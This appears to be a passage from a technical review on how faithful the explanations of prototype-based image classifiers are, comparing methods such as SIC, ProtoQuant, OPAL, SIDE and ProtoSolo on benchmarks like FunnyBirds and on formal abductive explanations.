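SIC uses a B-cos network to turn each photograph into a single vector of 128 numbers. For each class, it stores the vectors of three training photographs, which Wolf and colleagues call support images. To choose them, the training procedure groups the class's training vectors into three clusters and takes the real photograph nearest to the centre of each. The class score is:

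score = b + sum over the three support images of [ similarity / T ]

Here b is a constant and T is a scaling factor. The similarity is itself a B-cos unit with the support vector as its weights, so the score can be traced all the way back to the pixels.

A user sees the three similarities, a map of the new photograph for the predicted class, and a map of each support photograph. A developer could act on what these maps show. In one example, the network barely recognised a cat. The maps of the support photographs emphasised cats' eyes, but the new photograph showed just one eye. For the class "person" in the same photograph, one support map showed high credit for two round ceiling lights, which suggests that the network had mistaken them for eyes.

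SIC loses the comparison of parts that ProtoPNet offers, in which one head is presented as matching another. It gives a similarity score for two whole photographs and highlights the pixels that mattered in each, so the user has to work out which parts correspond. If both maps highlight a head and a tail, the user can't tell whether the heads matched, the tails did, or both. A small advantage of using a vector for the whole image is that it can record how many objects are present. A support photograph of two dogs had a high similarity to a new photograph of two dogs, while support photographs of one dog scored lower. ProtoPNet discards such counts because it keeps only the maximum similarity for each prototype.

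How SIC's accuracy compares with that of ordinary networks depends on the task. On Stanford Dogs, which covers 120 breeds, an ordinary ResNet50 reached 87.2%, a plain B-cos version 85.5% and SIC 83.5%. Of the 3.7 points lost, 1.7 are thus due to the B-cos arithmetic and 2.0 to the comparison with support images. On the Pascal VOC photographs, SIC matched or slightly exceeded ordinary networks, and on chest X-rays it lost 0.65 points.

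On X-rays, two of the three support maps for each class covered most of the image, and Wolf and colleagues concede that these maps are hard to interpret. They traced the problem to the model, which had not learned to separate the classes well. In a plot of the stored vectors, those of two support images with broad maps lay close together, even though one image came from a patient with lung opacity and the other from a patient without it. The broad maps led the researchers to discover this flaw, which an easier-to-read explanation, such as a small box on the lungs, would have hidden.

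### FunnyBirds

A synthetic dataset lets researchers test such maps without cutting holes in photographs. FunnyBirds, by Hesse and colleagues, contains computer-generated birds of 50 invented species, each defined by its beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. Because software renders the images, a tester can remove a beak or swap it for another species' beak and get a clean picture. The tester must convert the explanation into one importance value per part, usually by adding up the credit the map assigns within that part. The benchmark then compares these values with how the classifier's output changes when parts are altered.

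Completeness covers whether the explanation includes the parts that the classification needs. Correctness covers whether removing the parts with the most credit lowers the score the most. Contrastivity covers whether the explanation picks out what distinguishes the class from others. For networks with a ResNet50 backbone, Wolf and colleagues report:

| Model | Accuracy | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity |
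|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| B-cos | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| BagNet | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.99 |
| SIC | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.95 |

ProtoPNet's correctness of 0.24 is consistent with evidence from real photographs that its highlighting is a poor guide to what the score depends on. SIC does much better, but so does the plain B-cos network, so most of the improvement comes from the traceable arithmetic rather than the support images. Wolf and colleagues suggest that the remaining shortfall may come from how the benchmark adds up credit, which favours large parts such as wings over small ones such as eyes.

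BagNet, which has strict locality like PixPNet, has the highest correctness of the four. However, its accuracy on Stanford Dogs was only 62.3%, more than 20 points below SIC's. Small regions are enough to identify the synthetic birds in FunnyBirds, which are assembled from five interchangeable parts, but not to tell real dog breeds apart reliably. Results on FunnyBirds therefore underestimate how much accuracy is lost by making locality strict.

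The benchmark also scores a map by the total credit it gives each part. It can expose a map that credits the tail for a match on the head, but a map that placed all of the beak's credit on its outline would score the same as one that placed the same amount on the tip. The benchmark therefore can't verify the fine detail that is the main reason for using pixel attributions.

### Sums that stop at the feature grid

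*Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks* avoids any loss of accuracy by leaving the trained classifier alone. An ordinary classifier averages its feature grid and multiplies the result by a vector v for each class. The method splits this vector into a few prototypes that add up to it exactly:

v = p₁ + p₂ + … + p_k

The class score is then the sum of the prototypes' scores, and each prototype's score is an average over the cells of the grid. Unlike ProtoPNet's maximum, this average includes every cell, and each cell's contribution to the score is explicit. The paper shows that these contributions satisfy sensitivity, completeness, linearity and symmetry.

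These axioms apply from the final feature grid onwards. To show the result to a person, the method still enlarges the grid's values to the size of the photograph. In the two-layer network described earlier, the four values in the output grid could add up exactly to a class score, and the enlarged map would still highlight the corner opposite the lit pixel. An exact sum over cells doesn't correct this error, but a pixel attribution that satisfies linearity could, by tracing each prototype's score through the backbone.

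The exact sum also doesn't guarantee that the prototypes are meaningful, since any k vectors that add up to v would satisfy the same axioms. To get meaningful prototypes, the method first applies non-negative matrix factorisation to the features of a class's training images. This describes the features as sums of a few components, without subtraction, which tends to produce components that correspond to parts. With three components, the bird results typically show a head, a belly and a wing.

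These components can't fully reproduce v, however, so the method distributes the remainder among them. On ImageNet with a ResNet34, a classifier that used three initial components per class reached 16.4% accuracy, and adding the remainder restored the original 75.1%. Even with ten components, accuracy without the remainder was only 28.4%, so much of the information that separates the classes must be in the remainder. The method divides the remainder so that each share has a heat map similar to its component's, which keeps the prototypes in roughly the same places on the grid. This doesn't ensure that a share responds to the same visible feature as the component it joins, so a map may still highlight dogs' heads after the remainder has changed what the prototype measures there.

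The gain in accuracy is nevertheless substantial. A ProtoPNet with the same backbone reached 65.5% on ImageNet, almost ten points less.

### Does a token still stand for its patch?

A vision transformer represents each image patch as a vector called a token. Starting in the first layer, attention can make each token depend on any pixel in the image, so cutting off the later layers, as PixPNet does, would not prevent this. Whether a token still describes its patch depends on what the network learned.

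ProtoViT and similar models train the backbone together with the prototypes. *ProtoS-ViT* (Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues, 2024) keeps the backbone frozen. For ordinary photographs, it uses DINOv2, a large transformer trained without labels, whose tokens other researchers had found to retain local information. The layers that follow process each token separately before comparing it with the prototypes. So if DINOv2's tokens describe their patches, training the classifier can't change that.

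Turbé and colleagues report that training the backbone as well can improve classification but makes the explanations worse. With its backbone frozen, ProtoS-ViT reached only 85.2% on CUB-200-2011, compared with 90.5% for a simple linear classifier on the large version of DINOv2. It also drops the projection step, so its prototypes are not copies of any training patch.

Freezing a backbone preserves whatever locality it had but adds none. Turbé and colleagues acknowledge this and state that no single measure can guarantee spatial alignment. They argue that the attack of Sacha and colleagues tests robustness, since a network could resist it without encoding local information. They are right about networks that pass, because a token might hold a summary of the whole bird that small changes to the other pixels barely affect. But a failure proves that the match depends on pixels outside the box.

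Turbé and colleagues found that PIP-Net's prototypes land on the same body part very reliably, but that its contrastivity on FunnyBirds was zero. In their view, the network had gathered distinguishing features from across the image and stored them in the vectors of particular patches, with no direct relation to what those patches show. A prototype could then be located on the beak every time while its score depended on the tail.

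### What the 2026 designs test

*ProtoQuant* and *OPAL*, both from 2026, report high classification accuracy and stable or well-separated prototypes. To judge whether the patches they display are also accurate explanations, we need to know which tests the methods passed.

ProtoQuant's reference vectors lie close to the cell vectors of its frozen backbone, and Janusz and colleagues describe the resulting prototypes as grounded in the training data. This claim is looser than ProtoPNet's, because a reference vector lies near many training patches and need not equal any of them. On birds, ProtoQuant reached 87.6% accuracy with a ConvNeXt-Tiny backbone, less than a percentage point below the ordinary network.

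ProtoQuant's main pixel-level evidence is that the attack outside the box hardly lowered the transformer version's similarities, but this may be partly due to how it computes similarity. It converts the cosines between a cell and all the reference vectors into probabilities, using a multiplier α that makes the best match stand out. Suppose only two reference vectors matter, with cosines of 0.8 and 0.5, and α is 20. The best match then has a probability of 0.998. If an attack lowered its cosine to 0.7, it would lose a third of its lead, but its probability would only fall by 1.6%, to 0.982. A score this close to its maximum can therefore barely change even when the cosine depends on distant pixels. The stability of ProtoQuant's accuracy under the attack is more convincing evidence.

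The attack also doesn't rank the pixels inside the box or check that the box contains the most influential ones. Janusz and colleagues also use FunnyBirds, which removes whole parts, and the purity score that Nauta and colleagues used for PIP-Net. ProtoQuant's purity was 0.47, about the same as ProtoPNet's.

Purity depends heavily on the set-up. PIP-Net's original score of 0.93 came from a backbone altered to produce a 28 by 28 grid. When Janusz and colleagues used an ordinary 7 by 7 grid and trained much less of the backbone, purity fell to 0.34. Because they made both changes at once, we can't tell which mattered more, but the drop suggests that the earlier score is a poor guide to the purity of PIP-Net's method in general.

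OPAL makes a stronger claim about its explanations but tests it less. It reserves five output channels for each class and makes all channels compete at every cell, so a cell can strongly support only one of them. It keeps each channel's highest value, scales the list of these values to length 1, and predicts the class whose reserved channels best match the list. *OPAL* describes the image patch at a channel's highest cell as the exact evidence behind that channel's contribution.

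Each channel's highest value comes from one cell, but scaling the list to length 1 makes each channel's contribution depend on the others. If two channels have values of 0.6 and 0.8 and the rest are zero, the list already has length 1, so the first channel contributes 0.6. If the second value then fell to 0, the first channel would contribute 1, although nothing had changed at its own cell. The link between the cell and the patch is even weaker, because OPAL finds the patch by rescaling the cell's coordinates to the size of the image, which relies on the same assumption about position as ProtoPNet's software.

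OPAL's tests don't examine that assumption. OPAL classified images more accurately than an ordinary ConvNeXt-Tiny on all five datasets, including 85.6% against 84.2% on birds. It came second among prototype methods for part consistency and stability. Another test scored how often a class's prototypes peak in the same cell, from 0 (all in different cells) to 100 (all in one cell). Competition between channels cut this score on birds from 77.3 to 1.7.

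That result shows that the prototypes use different cells of the grid, but they may still rely on the same part of the bird, because neighbouring cells with large receptive fields can depend on almost the same pixels. Five boxes over the head, wing, belly, tail and feet could all get their scores from pixels on the head. A deletion test on each box would reveal this without changing the network.

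## How short can a faithful explanation be?

An explanation of a bird classifier's decision can be short because it points to few pixels, such as those in a box around a woodpecker's head, or because it lists few prototypes. An explanation that is short in one way may not be short in the other. A list may contain only ten prototypes even though each match depended on the whole photograph, and a small box may show just one of hundreds of matches that affected the result.

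### Counting the items

The full explanation of ProtoPNet's score for one bird species has 4,000 items: a similarity and a weight for each of 2,000 prototypes. Users normally see only 20 of these items. The full explanation is shorter when classes share prototypes. ProtoPool uses 202 prototypes for the same birds, so Carmichael and colleagues count 404 items in its full explanation.

PixPNet adds up the ten similarities of each class without weighting them, so the explanation of a class's score has only ten items. This also removes the need for the last stage of training, which can take up to 100 passes through the training data. However, resemblance to another species' prototypes no longer counts against a class.

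Those ten items fully account for the class score but not for the decision, because a woodpecker's score of 31 wins only if the other 199 species score lower. Comparing it with the runner-up takes 20 similarities, and comparing it with every species takes all 2,000. A user who wants to know why the network chose this species therefore needs to know which of these similarities were enough to determine the choice.

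### A list that guarantees the prediction

Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, define an explanation that answers this question. An abductive latent explanation is a set of facts about an image's feature grid and the prototypes such that every image for which the facts hold gets the same predicted class:

for every image x: if the facts hold for the feature grid of x, the network assigns x to class c

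The complete set of similarities always meets this condition, so the aim is to find a much smaller set that also does.

The example has two kinds of penguin and five prototypes. The prototypes have names only for the reader's convenience, because the network learns them as unnamed vectors.

| Prototype | Highest similarity in the image | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 1 | 10 | 0 |
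| Emperor neck patch | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Black back, white belly | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Royal beak | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Royal crest | 2 | 0 | 15 |

The emperor penguin scores 47 and the royal penguin 115. An explanation that shows only the strongest match would be "royal penguin, because of the royal beak". But another image could have the same royal beak match of 8, plus matches of 6 for the emperor beak and 7 for the emperor neck patch. The emperor would then win 137 to 115, although the royal beak would still be the strongest match.

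The simplest algorithm lists prototypes from the highest similarity downwards. Each unlisted prototype can then have any similarity from 0 up to the lowest one on the list. To test the list, the algorithm takes each rival class in turn and gives every unlisted prototype the permitted value that helps the rival most. If the predicted class still wins against all rivals, the list is long enough. For the penguins, the test gives:

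| Facts listed | Emperor's score in the worst case | Royal's score in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Royal beak 8 | 216 | 120 |
| Royal beak 8, emperor neck patch 3 | 81 | 95 |

Two facts are enough. The neck patch is evidence for the emperor penguin, the wrong class, but listing it shows that every remaining similarity is at most 3, which is too low for the emperor's score to reach the royal penguin's. A list of only the evidence for the royal penguin would have left out the neck patch.

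A more detailed algorithm lists distances between individual cells and prototypes, and uses geometry to bound the distances it doesn't list. If a cell is 1 from the head prototype, and the head and wing prototypes are 5 apart, the cell is between 4 and 6 from the wing prototype. Two known distances can narrow this further. If a cell is 3 from one prototype and 4 from another, and those prototypes are 5 apart, the cell lies within a sphere of radius 2.4 between them.

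The detailed algorithm adds distances until they guarantee the prediction, then checks each one and removes it if the guarantee holds without it. Removing any distance from the final list would break the guarantee, although a different list might be shorter. Neither algorithm needs the computationally demanding logic solvers that researchers use to find guarantees about pixels.

### Hundreds of facts for one bird

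Soria and colleagues trained a ProtoPNet for each of several image collections. The average lengths were:

| Images | Prototypes listed: correct predictions | Prototypes listed: wrong predictions | Cell distances listed: correct predictions | Cell distances listed: wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 8.8 | – | 6.2 | – |
| Cars | 12.3 | 140.6 | 992 | 31,634 |
| Cats and dogs | 67.9 | 122.8 | 749 | 18,130 |
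| Birds | 217 | 352 | 671 | 98,000 |

For a correctly classified bird, the list of prototypes needed to guarantee the prediction contained 217 on average. Soria and colleagues conclude that nearly all ordinary ProtoPNet explanations are misleading, since the ten strongest prototypes usually don't guarantee the prediction. Ten are probably too few for most birds, but the averages don't establish this for cars, where ten or fewer may have been enough for many correct predictions. Even when ten prototypes don't guarantee the prediction, they are misleading in this sense only if the user assumes they do. They can still accurately report ten contributions to the score.

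The lists are long partly because bird species resemble one another. Suppose all the weights are 1, and five of the predicted species' prototypes have a similarity of 6 and the other five a similarity of 2. The five strongest contribute 30 points, but a rival species with ten unlisted prototypes could score up to 6 on each, or 60 in total. The list has to continue down to a similarity of 3, where that rival's maximum falls to 30, and it must include every other species' prototype that scores above 3.

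The test is also stricter than necessary because it lets all unlisted similarities take their worst permitted values at once, even if no image could produce that combination. Soria and colleagues also had to loosen some limits because of errors in the software that computes distances. They regard the explanations' great length as a finding about the networks rather than a weakness of the method, but the method probably causes some of it.

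Wrong predictions needed much longer lists. For birds, they required all 98,000 combinations of 49 cells and 2,000 prototypes, although the bird results for cell distances come from only five photographs per species. This may be because wrong answers tend to win by small margins, which a little uncertainty can overturn. Soria and colleagues suggest using the list's length as a sign of the model's uncertainty. A user could benefit from this warning without reading the list.

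### Designs with shorter guarantees

Soria, Grastien and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond L2*, extended the method to networks that don't measure similarity by ordinary distance. On birds, the simple listing algorithm produced these averages:

| Network | Prototypes listed | Standard deviation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 314 | 218 | 83.9% |
| Gaussian ProtoPNet | 95 | 211 | 81.4% |
| ProtoPool | 67 | 44 | 82.5% |
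| TesNet | 58 | 156 | 86.8% |
| PIP-Net | 18 | 38 | 82.7% |

The Gaussian version represents each prototype as a bell-shaped distribution instead of a single point. ProtoPNet's figure differs from the one in the earlier paper, so the networks' figures can be compared only within this table. The standard deviations for PIP-Net and TesNet are more than twice their averages, so most of their lists must be short, with a few very long ones raising the average.

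PIP-Net has a structural advantage because its similarities can't exceed 1 and most of its weights are zero. Suppose the predicted class scores 12 and a rival class has three prototypes, with weights of 5, 4 and 2. The rival can't score more than 11 on any image, so the explanation doesn't need to mention its prototypes. Soria and colleagues conclude that sparse, non-negative weights make a network better suited to formal guarantees. TesNet's result is also encouraging, since it was the most accurate network in the table and had the second-shortest lists.

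All of these guarantees apply only from the feature grid onward. They ensure that any image with these similarities gets this class, but they don't identify which pixels produced the similarities. The shift network that highlighted the wrong corner could have a valid two-item explanation with both boxes in the wrong place. PIP-Net has the shortest lists in the table, but Turbé and colleagues suspect that it stores features from across the image in the vectors of particular patches.

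The guarantee can also apply to pixels. The explanation is then a set of pixels that fixes the prediction whatever the rest of the image contains. The pixels in the box around a single match are not always enough, since Sacha and colleagues changed some of ProtoPNet's predictions by altering only pixels outside such a box. Soria and colleagues argue that pixels are the wrong level of explanation for a human reader, but they concede that their own prototypes don't correspond directly to human concepts either.

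### Training a network to use fewer prototypes

Developers can train the network to base each class on fewer prototypes instead of searching for a short list afterwards. *SIDE* (Dubovik, Struski and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to InfoDisent, which turns the feature channels of an existing classifier into prototypes. InfoDisent lets almost every channel contribute a little. In one ImageNet example, 21 prototypes had an activation above 0.2 and 747 had less. The four strongest supplied only 30% of the class score, so an explanation showing just those four would have omitted most of the evidence.

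SIDE sets negative weights to zero, and a weight that reaches zero stays there. After a first round of training, it keeps only the largest weights, typically ten times as many as there are classes, and retrains the network to recover its accuracy. It also gives each class an independent probability instead of making the probabilities of all classes add up to 1. The last stage of training encourages only the correct class to exceed 50%. The explanation contains the prototypes of every class above that threshold, usually only one class.

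On birds, SIDE used an average of 6.3 prototypes per prediction and was 82.7% accurate, while InfoDisent used 2,048 and was 83.0% accurate. On ImageNet, SIDE used 8.6 prototypes and was 82.6% accurate, while InfoDisent used 768 and was 81.4% accurate. The unmodified classifier reached 83.4%.

SIDE's short list of prototypes fully accounts for the class score because the omitted prototypes have a weight of exactly zero. The list doesn't show that every other class stayed below 50%, because those scores depend on the other classes' prototypes, which it doesn't include.

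*ProtoSolo* (Peng, He and Chen, 2025) bases each class score on only one of the class's ten prototypes, the one most similar to the image. In the paper's example, a Laysan albatross had a similarity of 4.99 to a prototype of its own species and 1.92 to a western gull prototype, which gave class scores of 15.89 and 5.11. A user can follow this comparison from two pairs of pictures.

With so few prototypes, ProtoSolo classified birds less accurately than ProtoPNet (74.9% versus 79.2%). On cars, however, it reached 89.5%, more than three points above ProtoPNet, so whether using fewer prototypes lowers accuracy depends on the task.

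Papers differ in which prototypes they count as part of an explanation. Dubovik and colleagues count 2,000 for a ProtoPNet explanation of a bird, because every prototype can affect the score, while Peng and colleagues count only the ten that belong to the class. By Dubovik and colleagues' method, comparing ProtoSolo's winner with all the other species would take 200 prototypes.

### Does a shorter list hide more in each item?

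Using fewer prototypes would simplify a network's explanations if the network discarded redundant ones, but not if it packed more information into each.

ProtoSolo deliberately relies on a single prototype. With one ordinary prototype per class, ProtoPNet reached 72.6% accuracy on birds, and choosing the best of ten made almost no difference, at 72.4%. Peng and colleagues therefore redefined a prototype as the complete 7 by 7 map of one feature channel, which records how strongly the channel responds at every position, rather than the vector at one cell. This raised accuracy to 74.8%, which they attribute to the richer information in each comparison.

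Like ProtoPNet's software, the display boxes only the area with the highest values, but the comparison uses all 49 values, including those at positions where the channel doesn't respond. If a prototype has a 1 in one cell and zeros elsewhere, its squared distance is 1 from a map of all zeros and 2 from a map with the same 1 in the next cell. A slight shift in the bird's position could therefore make the match worse than if the channel hadn't responded at all, and a user who sees two boxes around similar heads wouldn't know why.

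ProtoSolo's formula also lets a prototype match any of the image's 64 channels. A map from a beak-sensitive channel could match one from a tail-sensitive channel if both channels responded in the same part of their photographs. Training may prevent this, but readers couldn't detect such a mismatch from the single similarity score.

ProtoSolo also leaves out projection, so a prototype is no longer an exact copy of anything in a training image. However, the average distance between a prototype and its nearest training map was only 0.01, small enough for the picture to represent the prototype well. Peng and colleagues draw the same conclusion about ProtoPNet without projection, but its average distance was 1.36. Under ProtoPNet's own formula, that distance gives a similarity of about 0.4, out of a maximum of about 9.2.

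The evidence on SIDE is more favourable, because its much shorter explanations were also more faithful. On FunnyBirds, a synthetic bird benchmark, it scored higher than InfoDisent for correctness and completeness, with 64 prototypes in total instead of 2,048. When Dubovik and colleagues combined each method with integrated gradients, a pixel attribution method, InfoDisent did better, though they treat this comparison only as a reference.

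However, FunnyBirds measures whether an explanation highlights the right parts, not how many different things a prototype responds to. Judging by the length of SIDE's explanations, each of its 310 bird prototypes is used for about four species on average. Some of this sharing makes sense. In the dog network, a prototype for large pointed ears helped to identify chihuahuas, basenjis and Pembroke corgis. But in the ImageNet network, one of the prototypes for "picket fence" responded to both thick pillars and mushroom stems. A user who saw this prototype shown with a fence post would need several more pictures to learn that it also responds to mushroom stems.

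### Must transparency cost understanding?

Wolf and colleagues suggest that the trade-off they met with their Shapley maps, which were accurate in principle but hard to read, probably applies to any explanation method. They don't argue for the general claim, but their results suggest an argument with three premises:

1. A faithful explanation must account for everything that affected the score.
2. Nearly every pixel affected the score.
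3. People can take in only a few items.

If all three hold, no faithful explanation of such a score can be understandable.

The claim about pixels has some support. Wolf and colleagues conclude from the Shapley maps that the prototypes cover most of the input. But this result comes from particular trained networks, so it can't be generalized to every method. In PixPNet's most local versions, most of the photograph can't affect a given cell, and Sacha and colleagues' masking greatly reduced the influence of pixels outside the box.

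Even if every pixel affects a similarity score, a few can contribute far more than the rest. Suppose 1,000 of the 50,176 pixels in a 224 by 224 photograph each contribute 0.004 to the score, and the others each contribute 0.00001. Then 2% of the pixels supply 89% of the score. Xu-Darme and colleagues' deletion tests suggest that some real matches are similarly concentrated, although the holes left by deleting pixels may have caused part of the loss in similarity.

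The limit on how much people can take in applies better to lists than to images. Someone reading 217 similarities has to go through them one by one, but an attribution map that covers exactly the woodpecker may highlight 15,000 pixels, and the reader still sees one bird. The HIVE study gives some support for a limit on lists, since ProtoTree's full tree overwhelmed people in pilot tests. But the study didn't vary the number of items while keeping everything else the same, so it doesn't show where the limit lies.

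That leaves the demand that a faithful explanation account for everything. The completeness axiom does require all the credits to add up to the score, but an explanation can meet that requirement with a few large items:

| Part of the photograph | Contribution to the head prototype's similarity |
|---|---|
| Head | 3.6 |
| Rest of the bird | 1.8 |
| Background | 0.6 |

The total is 6.0, so no credit is missing, but the reader loses detail within each region. The summary must still include the calculation method, because adding up pixel credits can give a different result from treating a region as a unit. If a score is 1 when pixels A, B and C are all present and 0 otherwise, each pixel gets a Shapley value of one third, so A and B together get two thirds. If A and B count as one unit, that unit and C get half each.

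An explanation can also leave something out and remain accurate, as long as it says so. "The head supplied 60% of this match" is true even though it doesn't describe the other 40%. ProtoPNet's box gives no such figure, so users are likely to assume that the rest of the photograph was irrelevant. Abductive explanations based on prototypes can also be accurate but incomplete. The two facts about the penguins guarantee the answer while leaving three of the five similarities unspecified.

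This reply shows that the argument doesn't prove the trade-off is unavoidable, but some decisions are still hard to explain. If a network's evidence is spread over hundreds of weak matches, a short explanation can report only a small share of it. Even if the explanation gives an accurate figure for the rest, the reader doesn't learn what the rest contains. In Gautam and colleagues' horse photographs, "40% from elsewhere" could have hidden the photographer's watermark, whereas a separate line for the lower left corner would have given the reader a reason to look there.

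Layered explanations can provide that detail without showing it all at once. The top layer could list a woodpecker's three strongest prototypes with their combined share of the class score, for example 14 points out of 20. A second layer would show the other prototypes and the runner-up class's score, and a third would divide each similarity among regions and then pixels. The totals must agree from one layer to the next. ProtoPNet's scoring sheet already makes this possible between prototypes and classes, and an attribution method that satisfies completeness could do the same between pixels and prototypes.

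A layered explanation would suit different readers, since a developer who suspects the model relies on a watermark needs the pixels, while a birdwatcher may only want the main match. What the top layer includes also matters more, because many users may never open the others. Participants in the HIVE study often accepted wrong predictions, so users may not look further when it would help most. A fair test would record whether people open the lower layers more often when the model is wrong, and whether they then change their minds.
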